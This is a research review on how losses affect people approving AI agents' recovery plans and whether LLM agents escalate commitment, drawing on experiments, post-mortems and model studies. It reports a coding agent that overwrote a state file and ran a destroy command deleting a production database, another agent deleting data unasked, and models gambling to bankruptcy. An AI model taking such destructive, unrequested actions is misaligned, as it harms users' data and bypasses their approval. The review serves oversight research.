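With 200 supporters, a leader who settles for an outcome of 0.45 has about a 24% chance of staying in office. A 50-50 gamble between 0.35 and 0.55 has the same average outcome but raises that chance to about 39%. A leader who is ahead at 0.55 has a 76% chance of staying in office after settling, but only 61% after a gamble of the same size. The leader does not value risk for its own sake, yet gambles when behind and plays safe when ahead, much as prospect theory would predict. Goemans and Fey apply the model to Germany's decision to begin unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War. German leaders knew that it would probably bring the United States into the war, but they were desperate for a peace they could survive politically. This one case can show that the explanation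 fits, but not how often leaders behave this way.

The break-even effect could also lead a manager to choose plan B, so a single incident is not enough to distinguish it from gambling for resurrection. Changing the manager's incentives could separate the two. If the company promised not to dismiss anyone over the outcome and paid the manager for each unit restored, gambling for resurrection should disappear, because plan A would then pay best. The break-even effect should remain, because the manager would still compare the outcome with the situation before the incident. The two motives also have different targets. A manager trying to keep the job would be as happy with a gamble that could restore 90 units as with one that could restore 100, but a manager trying to break even would want all 100.

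In most laboratory studies of loss chasing, participants bear their own losses. Imas's participants, for example, kept whatever money they had left, so those who raised their stakes could not pass the loss to an employer. The famous trading disasters are harder to interpret, because a trader hiding a loss large enough to end a career has little more to lose personally, however large the next bet, and may not care about breaking even for its own sake.

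Some people persist only to delay bad news. *Escalation of Commitment and CEO Departures* (Chulkov and Barron, 2021) models a chief executive who hides earlier mistakes by putting more into failing investments and leaves before the results become public. This can serve the executive even if the investments have no chance of succeeding. Better incentives may be hard to arrange, because a manager with a secure job and fair pay can still fear for their reputation.

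### Experiments that fix the future

Past spending gives people a good reason to persist only if it changes or reveals something about what comes next, or about how others will treat them. Some experiments remove most of these possibilities. In the lottery experiment by Ronayne and colleagues, participants knew the odds and could swap a ticket with a 10% chance of winning $10 for one with a 20% chance, free of charge. Among those who had worked for the worse ticket, 23% kept it, giving up $1 in expected winnings, a quarter of their participation fee. Among those who had received it without working, only 7% kept it. Learning, switching costs and work remaining cannot explain the 16-point difference.

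Money already spent has a weaker effect. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski (2025), in *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost*, point out that Arkes and Blumer's theater discounts may have told buyers something about the quality of the plays. To avoid this, they told 1,806 people in advance that the price of a ticket to a paid counting task would be set at random to $0.50, $1.50 or $2.50. People who paid $2 more worked only 1.1 minutes longer, compared with an average of about 14 minutes, and the difference was just short of significance even on a one-tailed test (*p* = 0.054). The researchers also varied how long viewers of 11,328 YouTube videos had to wait before they could skip an advertisement. Longer waits did not make people watch more overall, partly because more of them left before the video began.

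Other tests with controlled payoffs gave similar results. *Searching for the sunk cost fallacy* (Friedman, Pommerenke and colleagues, 2007) describes a computer game in which players dug for treasure on an island or paid to move to another. The researchers expected players to stay longer on islands that had cost more to reach, but found a "surprisingly small" effect. In *Sunk cost in investment decisions* (Negrini, Riedl and Wibral, 2022), participants continued less often after spending more. The paper suggests this is because people who judge the second investment by itself may be unwilling to risk a further loss.

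Effort may work differently from money. *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* reports two preregistered experiments in which people persisted more after working on something, even though stopping would waste nothing. They also persisted more after a partner had done the work. They persisted more when they thought the partner could see their decision, so reputation may explain some of the effect of a partner's work, but it's less likely to explain the effect of their own.

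The best evidence from outside the laboratory is about company takeovers. *In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) studied deals in which the buyer agreed to pay a fixed number of its own shares. If the stock market rose between the agreement and completion, the buyer paid more for reasons unrelated to the business it was buying. Moving from the lower to the upper quartile of these accidental costs made the buyer 8 to 9% less likely to sell the business later. Market movements after completion, which could not have changed the price, had no such effect.

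Because the extra cost was an accident, it was not a sign that the buyer had been especially optimistic about the business. Guenzel also found no sign that younger chief executives, who have more of a career to protect, were responsible for the result. After the chief executive who had made the deal left, 50 to 70% of the effect remained. Guenzel could not measure precisely what the delay cost the companies, for lack of detailed data on sale prices and on the cash flows of the businesses they kept.

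## Whether people approving an AI's recovery plan are affected

An executive holding on to an expensive acquisition is in a very different situation from an engineer deciding whether to approve an AI's plan. No published experiment appears to vary whether an approver has just suffered a loss and then measure how often that person approves a high-variance plan from an AI system. The closest experiments measure either how much people rely on AI when they could lose money or how they use AI advice after a bad result.

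### Choosing AI or human help when money is at risk

*Humans' Use of AI Assistance*, a set of studies by Bockstedt and Buckman in *Management Science*, compared two ways of paying people for the same work. Some participants earned money for performing well, while others began with a sum and lost money for performing badly. All could delegate the decision to a human or an AI assistant. Participants working for gains strongly preferred the human, even when they had seen the AI do better, but those facing losses delegated to the two at similar rates. The result held for simpler and more complex tasks and for different sums of money.

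Bockstedt and Buckman attribute the change to situational awareness, meaning people who could lose money paid closer attention. If an outage has the same effect, approvers would read a plan more carefully when data is missing, and a prior loss would improve their judgment.

Bizer, Filiz and colleagues expected a similar result and got the opposite. In *Casting out the devil with Beelzebub?* (2024), 200 students at a German university first did a tedious coding task. Half of them earned €5 in banknotes and could then lose €3 of it. The other half earned €2 and could win €3 more. Each student chose either an algorithm, with a 70% chance of the better result, or a human expert, with a 60% chance, to make the investment decision. In both groups the average payoff was €4.10 with the algorithm and €3.80 with the expert.

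Of the students who could lose money, 23% chose the expert, compared with 9% of those who could win it (*p* = 0.007). Prospect theory does not explain the difference, because the algorithm and the expert offered the same two results, €5 or €2, and the algorithm's better odds made it the better choice from any reference point. The threat of a loss seems to have changed how students felt about the adviser. Bizer and colleagues suggest that losing money already in hand feels more serious, and that people trust algorithms less when more seems to be at stake. They also cite an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2023) in which trust in a human's recommendation differed between gains and losses, but trust in a computer's did not.

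These findings might be compatible. Bockstedt and Buckman's participants began with a strong preference for people, and the threat of loss removed it. Most of the German students preferred the algorithm, and the threat weakened that preference from 91% to 77%. A threatened loss may make people less sure of whatever they would otherwise have chosen, though this is speculation that neither team proposes.

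Participants in the German experiment chose whom to rely on when a loss was possible but had not yet happened, whereas an approver decides whether to accept a particular plan after the loss. The participants also could not win back an earlier loss, so the experiment cannot show whether people want to break even.

### Whether people check more or less

An approver can also go wrong by not looking hard enough at a plan. In *The Role of Heuristics and Biases During Complex Choices* (2023), Gurney, Miller and Pynadath asked 397 people to find the best combination of two dial settings, where each combination had a hidden score. Participants could test as many combinations as they liked before submitting one. They did two tasks alone, then two with an AI helper that controlled one dial. The scores were points won for some participants and points lost for others.

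With the helper, people who were winning points tested about 6 fewer combinations than they had alone and did just as well. Those who were losing points tested about 20 fewer, and their results got significantly worse. Gurney and colleagues think some of them put too much faith in the helper. It was a simple search routine, and nobody had told the participants how it worked.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that losses make people pay attention. People in the loss version may have cut back more partly because they had tested more combinations when alone, which left more room to cut. They may also have seen the helper as a chance to stop an unpleasant task. An approver at the end of a long night could feel the same about an agent that offers a complete plan.

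A visible failure can also make people look harder for a while. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents at work. The participants ran tests and inspected results, but often did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, though much better at finding defects on some than on others. Visible failures could prompt them to look again, but the effect did not always last. An incident is a very visible failure, so an approver may be careful with the first proposal and less careful with the fourth.

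### After the advice has failed

Approvers who see a second proposal have often just watched the first one fail. In *AI Advisor or Human Expert?*, Stachowicz and Idzikowska studied a similar situation by asking 212 people to imagine three decisions that turned out badly: buying airline tickets, buying a winter jacket and investing in shares. The adviser was an AI for some participants and a human expert for others. The person had followed wrong advice in some stories and rejected correct advice in the rest.

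Participants then rated how willing they would be to use the same adviser again, from 1 to 5. After they followed wrong advice and lost money, the averages were 1.86 for the AI and 2.04 for the expert, so they were wary of both advisers and not significantly warier of the AI. After they rejected good advice, the averages were 3.56 and 3.95. Because followed advice was always wrong and rejected advice always right, Stachowicz and Idzikowska cannot separate the effect of having followed the advice from the effect of learning that the adviser was wrong. Becoming warier after bad advice is also sensible, and it would make an approver less likely to accept the agent's next gamble, though the wish to win everything back might have the opposite effect.

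Distrust after an error can look larger than it is. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) (DGP means data-generating process), participants estimated a probability, saw an AI's recommendation and could revise their estimate. Sometimes participants who were almost certain hardly changed their estimate when the AI contradicted them, which suggests that they thought the AI had made an obvious mistake. On the next task, these participants revised their estimate 10.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% in other cases. But once the analysis controlled for each person's general habits and the kind of recommendation they received, the gap shrank to less than one percentage point and was no longer significant. Most of the original gap came from people who regularly ignored the AI. Comparisons of approval records after failed and successful fixes will have the same problem.

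TWI Kreuzlingen's *Trust in interactions with AI systems* summarizes a project by Suraci, Cubitt, Starmer and a colleague in which participants could let an algorithm choose lotteries for them. Most were happy to use an algorithm that picked the highest average payoff, but fewer used one that tried to infer their tastes from earlier choices. After a lottery paid nothing, people were more likely to abandon the algorithm that guessed their tastes, but not the one that maximized the average. People approving an agent's repairs may forgive a failure more easily if they understand the rule the agent used to choose the repair.

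### Risk-taking with a chatbot after a loss

The closest experiment to an approver's situation is a master's thesis. Seabra (2024), in *AI and Decision-Making Under Risk*, had 138 people play two rounds of a game with 64 face-down cards. Participants decided how many cards to turn over and earned 20 cents for each one, but a single special card hidden among the 64 wiped out the round's earnings. Someone who turns over *k* cards therefore earns, on average,

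0.20 × *k* × (1 − *k*/64) euros.

Average earnings are highest at 32 cards, at €3.20. Turning over 23 cards is safer but earns €2.95 on average. About half of the participants could consult a chatbot before choosing. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and had instructions to ask how much risk the person wanted and to give advice based on expected utility theory.

In the second round, people without the chatbot chose 23.4 cards on average and those with it chose 28.4. The gap came mainly from people who had lost the first round. Those without the chatbot then played more cautiously than any other group, while those with it did not. The interaction between losing the first round and having the chatbot was significant after Seabra accounted for how many cards each person had chosen in the first round (*p* = 0.007).

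The losers without a chatbot fit the earlier evidence that people are cautious after settled losses, because the second round could not undo their losses from the first. The chatbot seems to have removed that caution. Seabra suspected that people felt less responsible when an AI was involved, but the evidence for this was weak, partly because the questionnaire on people's sense of control over their lives was unreliable. A simpler explanation is that the chatbot steered people toward 32 cards. About 25% of choices in the chatbot group were exactly 32, compared with about 7% in the other group.

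The chatbot made people take more risk, but in this game that was also the better choice for most of them. An agent that recommends a sound repair could similarly help an approver overcome excessive caution after a bad incident, but one that recommends plan B could remove useful caution.

The thesis has clear limits. Only 31 people in the chatbot group lost the first round. People who turned over more cards were more likely to hit the special one, so participants were not equally likely to lose. More than half of the people who began the survey never finished it, and participants received their winnings only if they won a raffle. Nobody could win back the first round's loss, so the experiment does not show how people respond to gambles that could restore everything.

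### The pull of the proposal

Some of the risk an approver takes comes from the proposal rather than the loss. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, measured this influence in 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions. Participants first divided an imaginary pension balance among eleven investment products. They were then randomly assigned to see either an aggressive or a conservative portfolio from an AI system, and could revise their choice. A bonus depended on performance.

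In Choi and colleagues' study, about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations showed up in participants' final portfolios. Four in five people revised their portfolios, and those who did mostly moved about halfway toward the advice. The aggressive advice led people to take more risk for a higher expected return, with no detectable change in return relative to risk. Adding a short written rationale made no detectable difference. The study did not give anyone a prior loss, so it is a useful baseline. If a risky proposal raises risk-taking by itself, an approver who accepts one after an outage might have accepted it without the outage.

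An approver cannot move halfway toward a proposal. They accept it or reject it, and the fear of wrongly overruling the agent may then matter more. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) contains a model of this. People in the model suffer an extra loss when they go against a machine's recommendation and turn out to be wrong, so they follow the machine too often. Suppose the approver in the worked case feels such a loss, worth *D* units, if they reject plan B and the repair would have worked:

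- Plan A: 55 − 0.5 × *D*
- Plan B: 50

Once *D* is more than 10 units, the approver accepts plan B even without wanting to gamble or break even. In the worked case, plan A uses up the copy, so nobody would find out whether the repair would have worked. But an approver could still expect colleagues to ask why they had overruled the agent. An experiment on prior losses has to rule out this explanation, because it also predicts more approvals of whatever the agent proposes.

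### DataTalks.Club

Real incidents contain details that experiments leave out. One of the best documented happened on the night of 26 February 2026 to Alexey Grigorev, founder of DataTalks.Club, a community that runs online data courses. He described it in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, written under the name alexeyondata.

Grigorev was moving a different website to Amazon's cloud with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He managed his servers with Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud infrastructure from written descriptions. He decided to add the new site to the set-up that already ran the course platform. The agent advised him to keep the two separate, but sharing would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

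Terraform keeps a list of everything it has built in a *state file*. Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the file was still on the old one. When the agent ran Terraform at about 10 p.m., Terraform had no record of the existing servers and began to build everything again. Grigorev noticed a long list of new resources, found it suspicious and stopped the agent. By then some duplicates existed.

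He asked the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those. While it worked, he fetched the Terraform folder, including the state file, from his old computer and pointed the agent to the folder so it could compare the two sets of resources. He did not notice that the agent had unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which described the live course platform.

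The agent then reported that it could not finish the deletion as planned and would run "terraform destroy" instead, which removes everything in the state file. It said this would be cleaner because Terraform had created the resources. Grigorev found this logical and did not stop it. At about 11 p.m. the course platform went down. The command had deleted the network, the automated backups that he could see, and the database, which held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries.

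Around midnight he paid for faster support from Amazon, which added about 10% to his cloud bill. Support staff found a backup he could not see and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. One table in it held 1,943,200 rows.

Grigorev probably did not see himself as gambling to undo a mistake. He had suffered a small loss, and a single command looked like it would put everything back as it had been, but he writes that he believed it would delete only the duplicates. The stakes make his account plausible. Suppose finishing the clean-up by hand would have taken an hour worth $100, and the database was worth $100,000. Running the command would be worthwhile only if the chance of deleting the database was below 1 in 1,000. A few unwanted servers are a poor reason to take a bigger risk than that, so he more likely thought the chance was zero or did not think about it at all.

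Attachment to the plan does not explain much either, because an hour earlier he had readily stopped his own deployment when he saw the long list of new resources. The second time, he had no list to look at. Terraform can show in advance what a destroy command will remove, and the database would have been on that list. The clean-up was also already under way, and the agent's change of method appeared as the next step in a job he had agreed to, so it may not have felt like a new decision.

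Grigorev approved the plan only by not objecting. His timeline refers to an "auto-approve" command, which means that Terraform did not ask for confirmation. He read what the agent intended to do and let it continue. (In the deletion at the software company PocketOS in April 2026, by contrast, the agent did not ask anyone.) Not objecting takes less effort than explicitly approving, so people may let through plans that they would have questioned if they had to say yes.

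As is usual with post-mortems, he wrote the account after making the mistake himself, and he may remember his beliefs as clearer than they were. It does record that during the 24 hours when the loss was large and unresolved, he paid for help, prepared an empty database for a possible restore and set up new protection against deletion. These steps were cautious, but nobody was offering him a risky shortcut.

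### Knight Capital

Recovery steps could make matters worse long before AI agents proposed them. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a faulty software release. The main source is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that closed the case brought by the SEC, the US market regulator.

Knight had installed new code on the system that sent its orders to stock exchanges, but the code was missing from one of eight servers, which still had an old function on it. According to the SEC, a change in 2005 had made the function defective, and Knight had left it in the system despite no longer intending to use it. On the morning of 1 August, incoming orders triggered the function, and it began sending orders to the market without stopping.

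Staff tried to fix the problem while the system was running. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. That made things worse, because orders arriving at those servers now set off the old function too. Courthouse News reports that the system sent more than 4 million orders to the market to fill 212 customer orders, and traded more than 397 million shares. The trouble lasted about 45 minutes, so the eventual loss was roughly $10 million a minute.

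Removing the latest change is the standard cautious response to a bad release, and it usually works. The staff seem to have blamed the new code when the old code was at fault. A gamble to break even would have been something like keeping the unwanted shares in the hope that prices would recover.

Switching off the whole system would have stopped the orders at once, but Knight would have been sure to lose business. The staff may have kept looking for a repair to avoid that sure loss, as prospect theory predicts. But they would have done the same if they thought they were minutes from the answer, or if they did not know how quickly the losses were growing. The SEC also faulted Knight for lacking procedures to guide staff in such a situation. We cannot tell from this case which of these explanations is right, and it involved no AI and no separate approver.

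### Pilots who fly on into bad weather

Unlike these incidents, the evidence from aviation includes an experiment on professionals in a realistic setting. Researchers use the term *plan continuation error* for the tendency to continue with an original plan after conditions have changed. Douglas Wiegmann, Juliana Goh and David O'Hare studied it in a 2002 paper in *Human Factors*. Pilots flew a simulated cross-country trip under visual flight rules, which require weather clear enough for pilots to see where they are going. Some met bad weather early in the trip and others later.

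Pilots who met the weather early flew on for longer before diverting than those who met it late, and they judged the weather to be better. The opposite would be expected if the time and effort already invested made pilots reluctant to turn back. More experienced pilots turned back sooner. Wiegmann and his colleagues concluded that pilots pressed on at least partly because they misread the situation, rather than because they became more willing to take risks as they invested more in the flight.

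Losses may still play a part. In a 1995 experiment, O'Hare and Smitheram had found that pilots who thought about the decision in terms of losses were more likely to press on than those who thought in terms of gains, as prospect theory predicts. Neither experiment gave pilots a real loss beforehand, and a simulator has no passengers waiting at the destination.

The 2002 result does resemble the two computer incidents in one respect, because in all of them people continued with something dangerous that they believed was safer than it was. A wish to recover a loss could encourage that kind of belief, as the optimism of Arkes and Blumer's students suggests, but people can also misjudge a situation without having lost anything.

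### Why cases cannot give a rate

Fifty post-mortems in which an approver accepted a risky recovery plan that then failed would look like strong evidence that prior losses cause risky approvals, but they would not show it. The post-mortems would look the same if losses had no effect, because nobody proposes a recovery plan until something has gone wrong, so every approver would have suffered a prior loss.

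At a hypothetical company, approvers face the same kind of risky plan 1,000 times a year after incidents and 1,000 times a year during routine maintenance. They approve it 30% of the time in both settings, and one approved plan in ten ends badly, so each setting produces 30 disasters a year. Someone who reads only the reports on failed recoveries sees 30 cases in which an approver took a risk after losing data. Without the maintenance figures, they cannot tell that approvers were just as willing to take that risk during maintenance. They also miss the 270 approvals after incidents that turned out well, because a risky plan that succeeds tends to look like a competent repair.

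The stories that reach the public are even less representative. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 4,367 (about 2.7%) that described an agent behaving in ways its user had not wanted. That share is a poor guide to how often agents fail, because people post about things that annoy or alarm them. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users and concluded that neither Reddit reports nor people's unprompted memories reliably show how common failures are. Users thought the most severe failures were also the hardest to notice, so some bad approvals may never be reported.

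Cases can show what is possible and suggest explanations that laboratory experimenters would miss. The replaced state file is an example, because few experimenters would think to test whether an approver knows which database a command will reach. Learning whether a loss changes approval requires comparing approvers who have had the loss with similar approvers who face the same plan without it.

### An experiment that would settle it

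Such an experiment could use plans A and B from the worked case (55 units for certain or an even chance of all 100), with real money at stake. Participants would act as approvers in a simulated outage. The agent would state the odds, and the computer would draw the result.

Every participant should have 200 units when they choose. Some start with 200 and lose nothing. Others start with 240, 300 or 360 and lose 40, 100 or 160 to a random fault before the agent does anything. All participants then have the same money and the same possible outcomes, so the normative rule implies that all groups should approve plan B equally often. Losses are assigned at random, which avoids the problem in Seabra's thesis, and the fault is not evidence of how good the agent is.

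Changing the size of the loss also changes whether plan B can cancel it, even if the plan stays the same. The table shows each plan's value under prospect theory, with the 1992 parameters, for someone who still counts the earlier loss.

| Earlier loss | Can plan B cancel it? | Value of plan A | Value of plan B | Preferred plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No loss to cancel | 34.0 | 24.2 | A |
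| 40 units | Yes, but so can plan A | 10.8 | −10.8 | A |
| 100 units | Yes, and plan A cannot | −64.1 | −58.8 | B |
| 160 units | No | −135.2 | −134.0 | B, barely |

If people want to break even, they should approve plan B most often after losing 100 units. If losses simply make people reckless, approval should keep rising with the size of the loss. If losses make them cautious, approval should be lower than in the group that lost nothing. That difference would be hard to see if few people in that group approved plan B, so the experimenters should also run a version in which the repair is more likely to work. They should run a long-shot version too, because the realization effect appeared most clearly with long shots.

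For half of the people in each losing group, the loss stays open: the incident screen shows the missing units, and whatever the plan restores goes toward them. The other half pay the loss, confirm the payment and see the incident close. A surviving copy then turns up, and they choose between the same two plans. Both halves should wait equally long before choosing, so that the effect of settling a loss can be separated from the effect of having time to cool off, which may not be possible in the casino data. If settling a loss closes the mental account, the people who paid should choose like people who lost nothing.

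The last factor is who started the plan. Half of the participants approve an earlier stage of the recovery themselves, and the other half read that a colleague approved it. Almost anyone should be willing to approve that stage, because otherwise differences in preference could explain the result, as they could in Staw's experiment. Its outcome should also not be evidence of whether plan B will work. If people persist because a plan is theirs, those who approved the earlier stage should approve plan B more often, even when they have lost nothing.

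The agent should recommend plan B to some participants and plan A to others at random, as Choi and colleagues did with their portfolios. This would show how much of the approval comes from following the agent. Participants should also receive the same basic pay whatever happens, so that nobody gambles to save a job. After choosing, they should say how likely they thought the repair was to work, with a small bonus for repeating the stated odds correctly. This would help distinguish the mistake of remembering 50% as 60% from the mistake of approving the plan while knowing the odds are 50%.

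The experiment would need about 3,300 participants. If 30% of people who lost nothing approve plan B, a 90% chance of detecting a rise to 40% requires about 470 participants in each of the seven groups, one with no loss and two for each size of loss. Finding out whether a loss affects people who started the plan differently from people who inherited it would take about four times as many, if that difference is also ten percentage points. Few companies have that many engineers on call, so most participants would have to come from the general public. A smaller group of engineers could then take the most important test, which compares choices after an open loss of 100 units with choices after no loss.

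## Whether AI models that write recovery plans show the same tendencies

An approver can accept or reject only the plans an agent proposes, so approval is a weaker safeguard if the agent, like the approver, favors riskier plans after a failure. For example, if an agent proposes a reckless plan in 10% of ordinary incidents and the approver accepts 20% of those plans, reckless plans run in 2% of ordinary incidents. If the approver accepts 40% after a first fix has failed, reckless plans run in 4% of those incidents when the agent's proposals stay the same, but in 12% when the agent also proposes them three times as often.

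There are two reasons to expect human-like errors from an AI agent, even though it has no savings or career to lose. The large language models behind these agents learn from text that people wrote, and may pick up people's habits. They also generate each step from their input text, called the context, which usually includes a record of what the agent has already tried. Late in an incident, that record may consist mostly of failed fixes.

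### Ten steps down a dead end

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested whether such a record keeps an agent on the wrong path. They wrote a program that builds small collections of documents about fictional people and events, each collection with a question. In one, the agent must find which organization the curator of the "Norwick Trials" founded. A chain of four documents leads to the answer, while another chain follows the event's organizing committee and does not reach it.

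Before the agent began, Xiao and Yu put ten search steps into its record as if it had already taken them. In some runs these steps followed the dead end, and in others they were searches on unrelated documents. The agent could then search or open documents a total of 12 times. They counted a change of strategy if at least one search returned mostly documents from the productive chain.

| Model | Changed strategy, neutral record | Changed strategy, dead-end record | Drop in points |
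|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 100% | 85% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 100% | 95% | 5 |
| GLM-5 (Z.AI) | 100% | 82.6% | 17.4 |
| Qwen3-Next (Alibaba) | 87% | 23.5% | 63.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 (MiniMax) | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Eight of the nine models that took this test changed strategy significantly less often after the dead end than after the equally long neutral record, so length alone does not explain the drop. More capable models were not reliably less affected. Opus 5's rate fell by more than that of Anthropic's smaller Haiku 4.5, which fell by 6.7 points.

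In a separate comparison, the researchers described identical work either as the agent's own or as a previous assistant's notes. They detected no difference in any model. Qwen3-Next changed strategy 8 points less often when the work was described as someone else's, the opposite of what self-justification predicts, but the difference was not significant. If models persisted because a plan was theirs, as Staw thought people do, they should have changed strategy less often when the work was described as their own. The result also suggests that handing a stalled repair to a fresh agent would not help much if that agent reads the same notes.

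Two features of the design limit how far the results apply to incidents. The prompt told the agent to continue its investigation from where it had left off, which a model shown a dead-end record could take as an instruction to stay on the same path. The invented steps also used up none of the agent's moves, since it had 12 left in either case. The experiment therefore measures persistence with a failing approach, not the wish to recover a loss.

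In an exploratory version, the agent ran the searches itself. The researchers rigged the first five to favor the dead end, then let the agent search freely. Qwen3-Next, which had seemed by far the most likely to stay with a failing strategy, now mostly ended its run too early. It reached a free search in only 25 of 200 trials and changed strategy in 24 of those. Opus 5 almost always reached a free search and changed strategy about 85% of the time. These rates are hard to compare between models because the trials that reached a free search are a selected group, but they do show that an agent can behave differently when it builds up the record itself than when researchers write it.

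### Coding agents that keep repairing

Agents that fix software do work that is closer to incident work, and they often carry on too long. *Failure as a Process* (2026) examines runs by coding agents that work through a command line. Only 18% of the failed runs ended soon after the error had become unrecoverable. The most wasteful pattern was repairing the wrong problem, where the agent made one plausible fix after another and never rechecked its diagnosis. This happened in 24% of failed runs but accounted for 39% of the wasted work.

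Knight Capital's staff seem to have made the same mistake when they removed the code that was working. An approver would see this mistake as a series of proposals that each look reasonable. But the evidence does not show that past effort kept the agents going, because an agent that has misread the fault may not know that its repairs cannot work.

Stopping sooner would not always be better. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compares agents on 416 tasks that some solved and others did not. On the same task, the agents that succeeded took about 10% more steps on average than those that failed. When a fault interrupts a coding agent's repair, *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) counts it as an error both to keep trying after the agent has enough evidence that it is blocked and to hand the problem over before it has that evidence or while it could still fix the fault.

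### Business stories

Most experiments on sunk cost in models use short written scenarios, as the classic studies of people did. An early example, *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025), tested OpenAI's o4-mini on Staw's two-division case. When the division the model had chosen did badly, the model gave it an average of $4.65 million of the next $20 million, compared with $14.41 million when the division did well. Staw's students had given more after bad results than after good ones.

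When o4-mini had only inherited the failing choice, it gave the division $5.18 million, slightly more than when it had made the choice itself. Self-justification predicts the reverse. The result does not prove that o4-mini judged the divisions well, because Staw's case has no clear right answer.

The model showed little escalation as an adviser either. It supported none of 500 proposals by a vice president to reinvest in a division that had done badly. But it supported only 28 of 500 proposals to reinvest in one that had done well, so it may have objected to that kind of proposal regardless of how the division had done.

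Barkett and colleagues found much more escalation in two other situations. In the first, two copies of the model exchanged three rounds of messages about a division that had done badly. They escalated in 46.2% of 249 trials when the prompt made one copy the decision maker and the other its assistant, and in 99.2% of 251 trials when it made them equal partners. This would be worrying for recovery systems in which several agents agree on a plan, but the figures need checking. The paper also gives 46.2% and 99.2% as the average share of the money that went to consumer products in each group, yet it puts the average for all 500 trials at 48.7%. Groups of nearly equal size with those averages would have a combined average of about 73%.

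In the second situation, the prompt cast the model as a finance executive who had championed a declining division for two decades. The executive held stock options tied to the division, feared dismissal, was going through a divorce and had a child's college fees to pay. On average, the model gave the division 69% of a $50 million budget. Nobody ran the same case without these pressures, so their effect is unknown. The executive had good private reasons to fund the division, much like the manager who gambles for resurrection, so the model may simply have played the part it was given.

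A more recent test found no sunk cost effect. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, gave business stories to gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, with and without a sentence about earlier investment. In people, such a sentence raises the share who continue by about 35 percentage points. In the model, the difference was exactly zero in nine of twelve versions of the test and less than 2 points in the other three, with 160 responses per version. The versions varied in whether they used textbook stories or invented projects and whether they named the experiment.

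The stories may have made the answer too easy by stating that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective. Arkes and Blumer's airline story did not specify which option cost less. An agent responding to an incident rarely has a sentence in its context that identifies the better option.

Other studies have found different results. *CogBias* (2026) reports a 2024 finding by Malberg and colleagues that models recommend continuing failing projects when a prompt mentions sunk costs, even when the expected value favors stopping. Bose cites a 2026 study by Pagliaro that measured weak or negligible sunk cost effects in eight models. Differences between models and in the wording of the stories could explain the conflict. If the effect depends that much on wording, it is a poor basis for predicting what a recovery agent will do.

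### Open and settled losses

People tend to take fewer risks after a settled loss than after an open one, although replications are mixed. *Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) tested 25 models for this pattern. The prompts described a casino customer with an open or a settled result, and the models chose the next wager, from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs, and a level of risk from 1 to 5.

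The models reacted to the descriptions, but differently from people. They raised their wagers after large open losses, as the human findings suggest, but lowered them after small open losses. They also wagered more after large settled losses than after small ones, whereas large settled losses made customers more cautious in the Swiss casino records that inspired the prompts. Walsh and Barkett combined all 25 models in these estimates, so a model that followed the human pattern could have gone unnoticed.

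They then averaged the internal activity of Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, on prompts with settled results and on matched prompts with open ones. They took the difference between the two averages as a direction that represents "settled." On new pairs of prompts, this direction usually distinguished settled results from open ones, including in 81% of pairs about betting or investing. But adding the direction to the model's activity while it was choosing did not change the typical wager. The average wager shifted slightly, and subtracting the direction did not reverse those shifts.

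Gemma's activity therefore contained the distinction, but it did not seem to drive Gemma's choices, at least at the one layer tested. If larger models work the same way, telling a recovery agent that an incident is closed would not reliably make its next proposal more cautious.

### Gambling and trading

Newer work tests models in repeated gambles, where a loss can lead directly to the next choice. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six models play a slot machine that paid three times the stake 30% of the time, for an average loss of 10 cents per dollar bet. Each model started with $100 and could stop at any time. When every bet was $10, the models went bankrupt in 0 to 3% of games. When they could choose any bet from $5 to $100, the rate ranged from 5% to 72%.

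Being able to choose again after a loss seems to matter most. Lee and colleagues tested this with a slot machine game on LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. With a stake fixed at $70, the model usually stopped after its first loss and went bankrupt in 2% of games. When it picked one stake at the start and kept it, the rate rose to 5%. When it picked a new stake every round, the rate rose to 85%, and it played about 16 rounds. An agent that drafts a new repair after each failure also chooses again each time, although a good repair, unlike this slot machine, is worth trying.

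It is less clear whether the models were chasing losses. After one loss, models that could choose their bets increased the share of their balance that they bet by 58% on average. Part of this increase occurs because a loss shrinks the balance, so the same dollar bet becomes a larger share. If a model loses a first bet of $10, a 58% increase in the share raises its next bet to about $14. After a win, the share rose by only 28%, but the balance was larger, so the next bet would be about $15. On these averages, the models raised their bets in dollars about as much after winning as after losing. The averages are also too high, because the researchers counted any reduction in the share as no change.

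Asking a model to set its own profit target roughly doubled the bankruptcy rate in a related investment game, from about 19% to 36%. The models raised their targets during play in nearly half of those games. The six models are small or old by current standards, so the rates are weak evidence about the agents that companies now sell.

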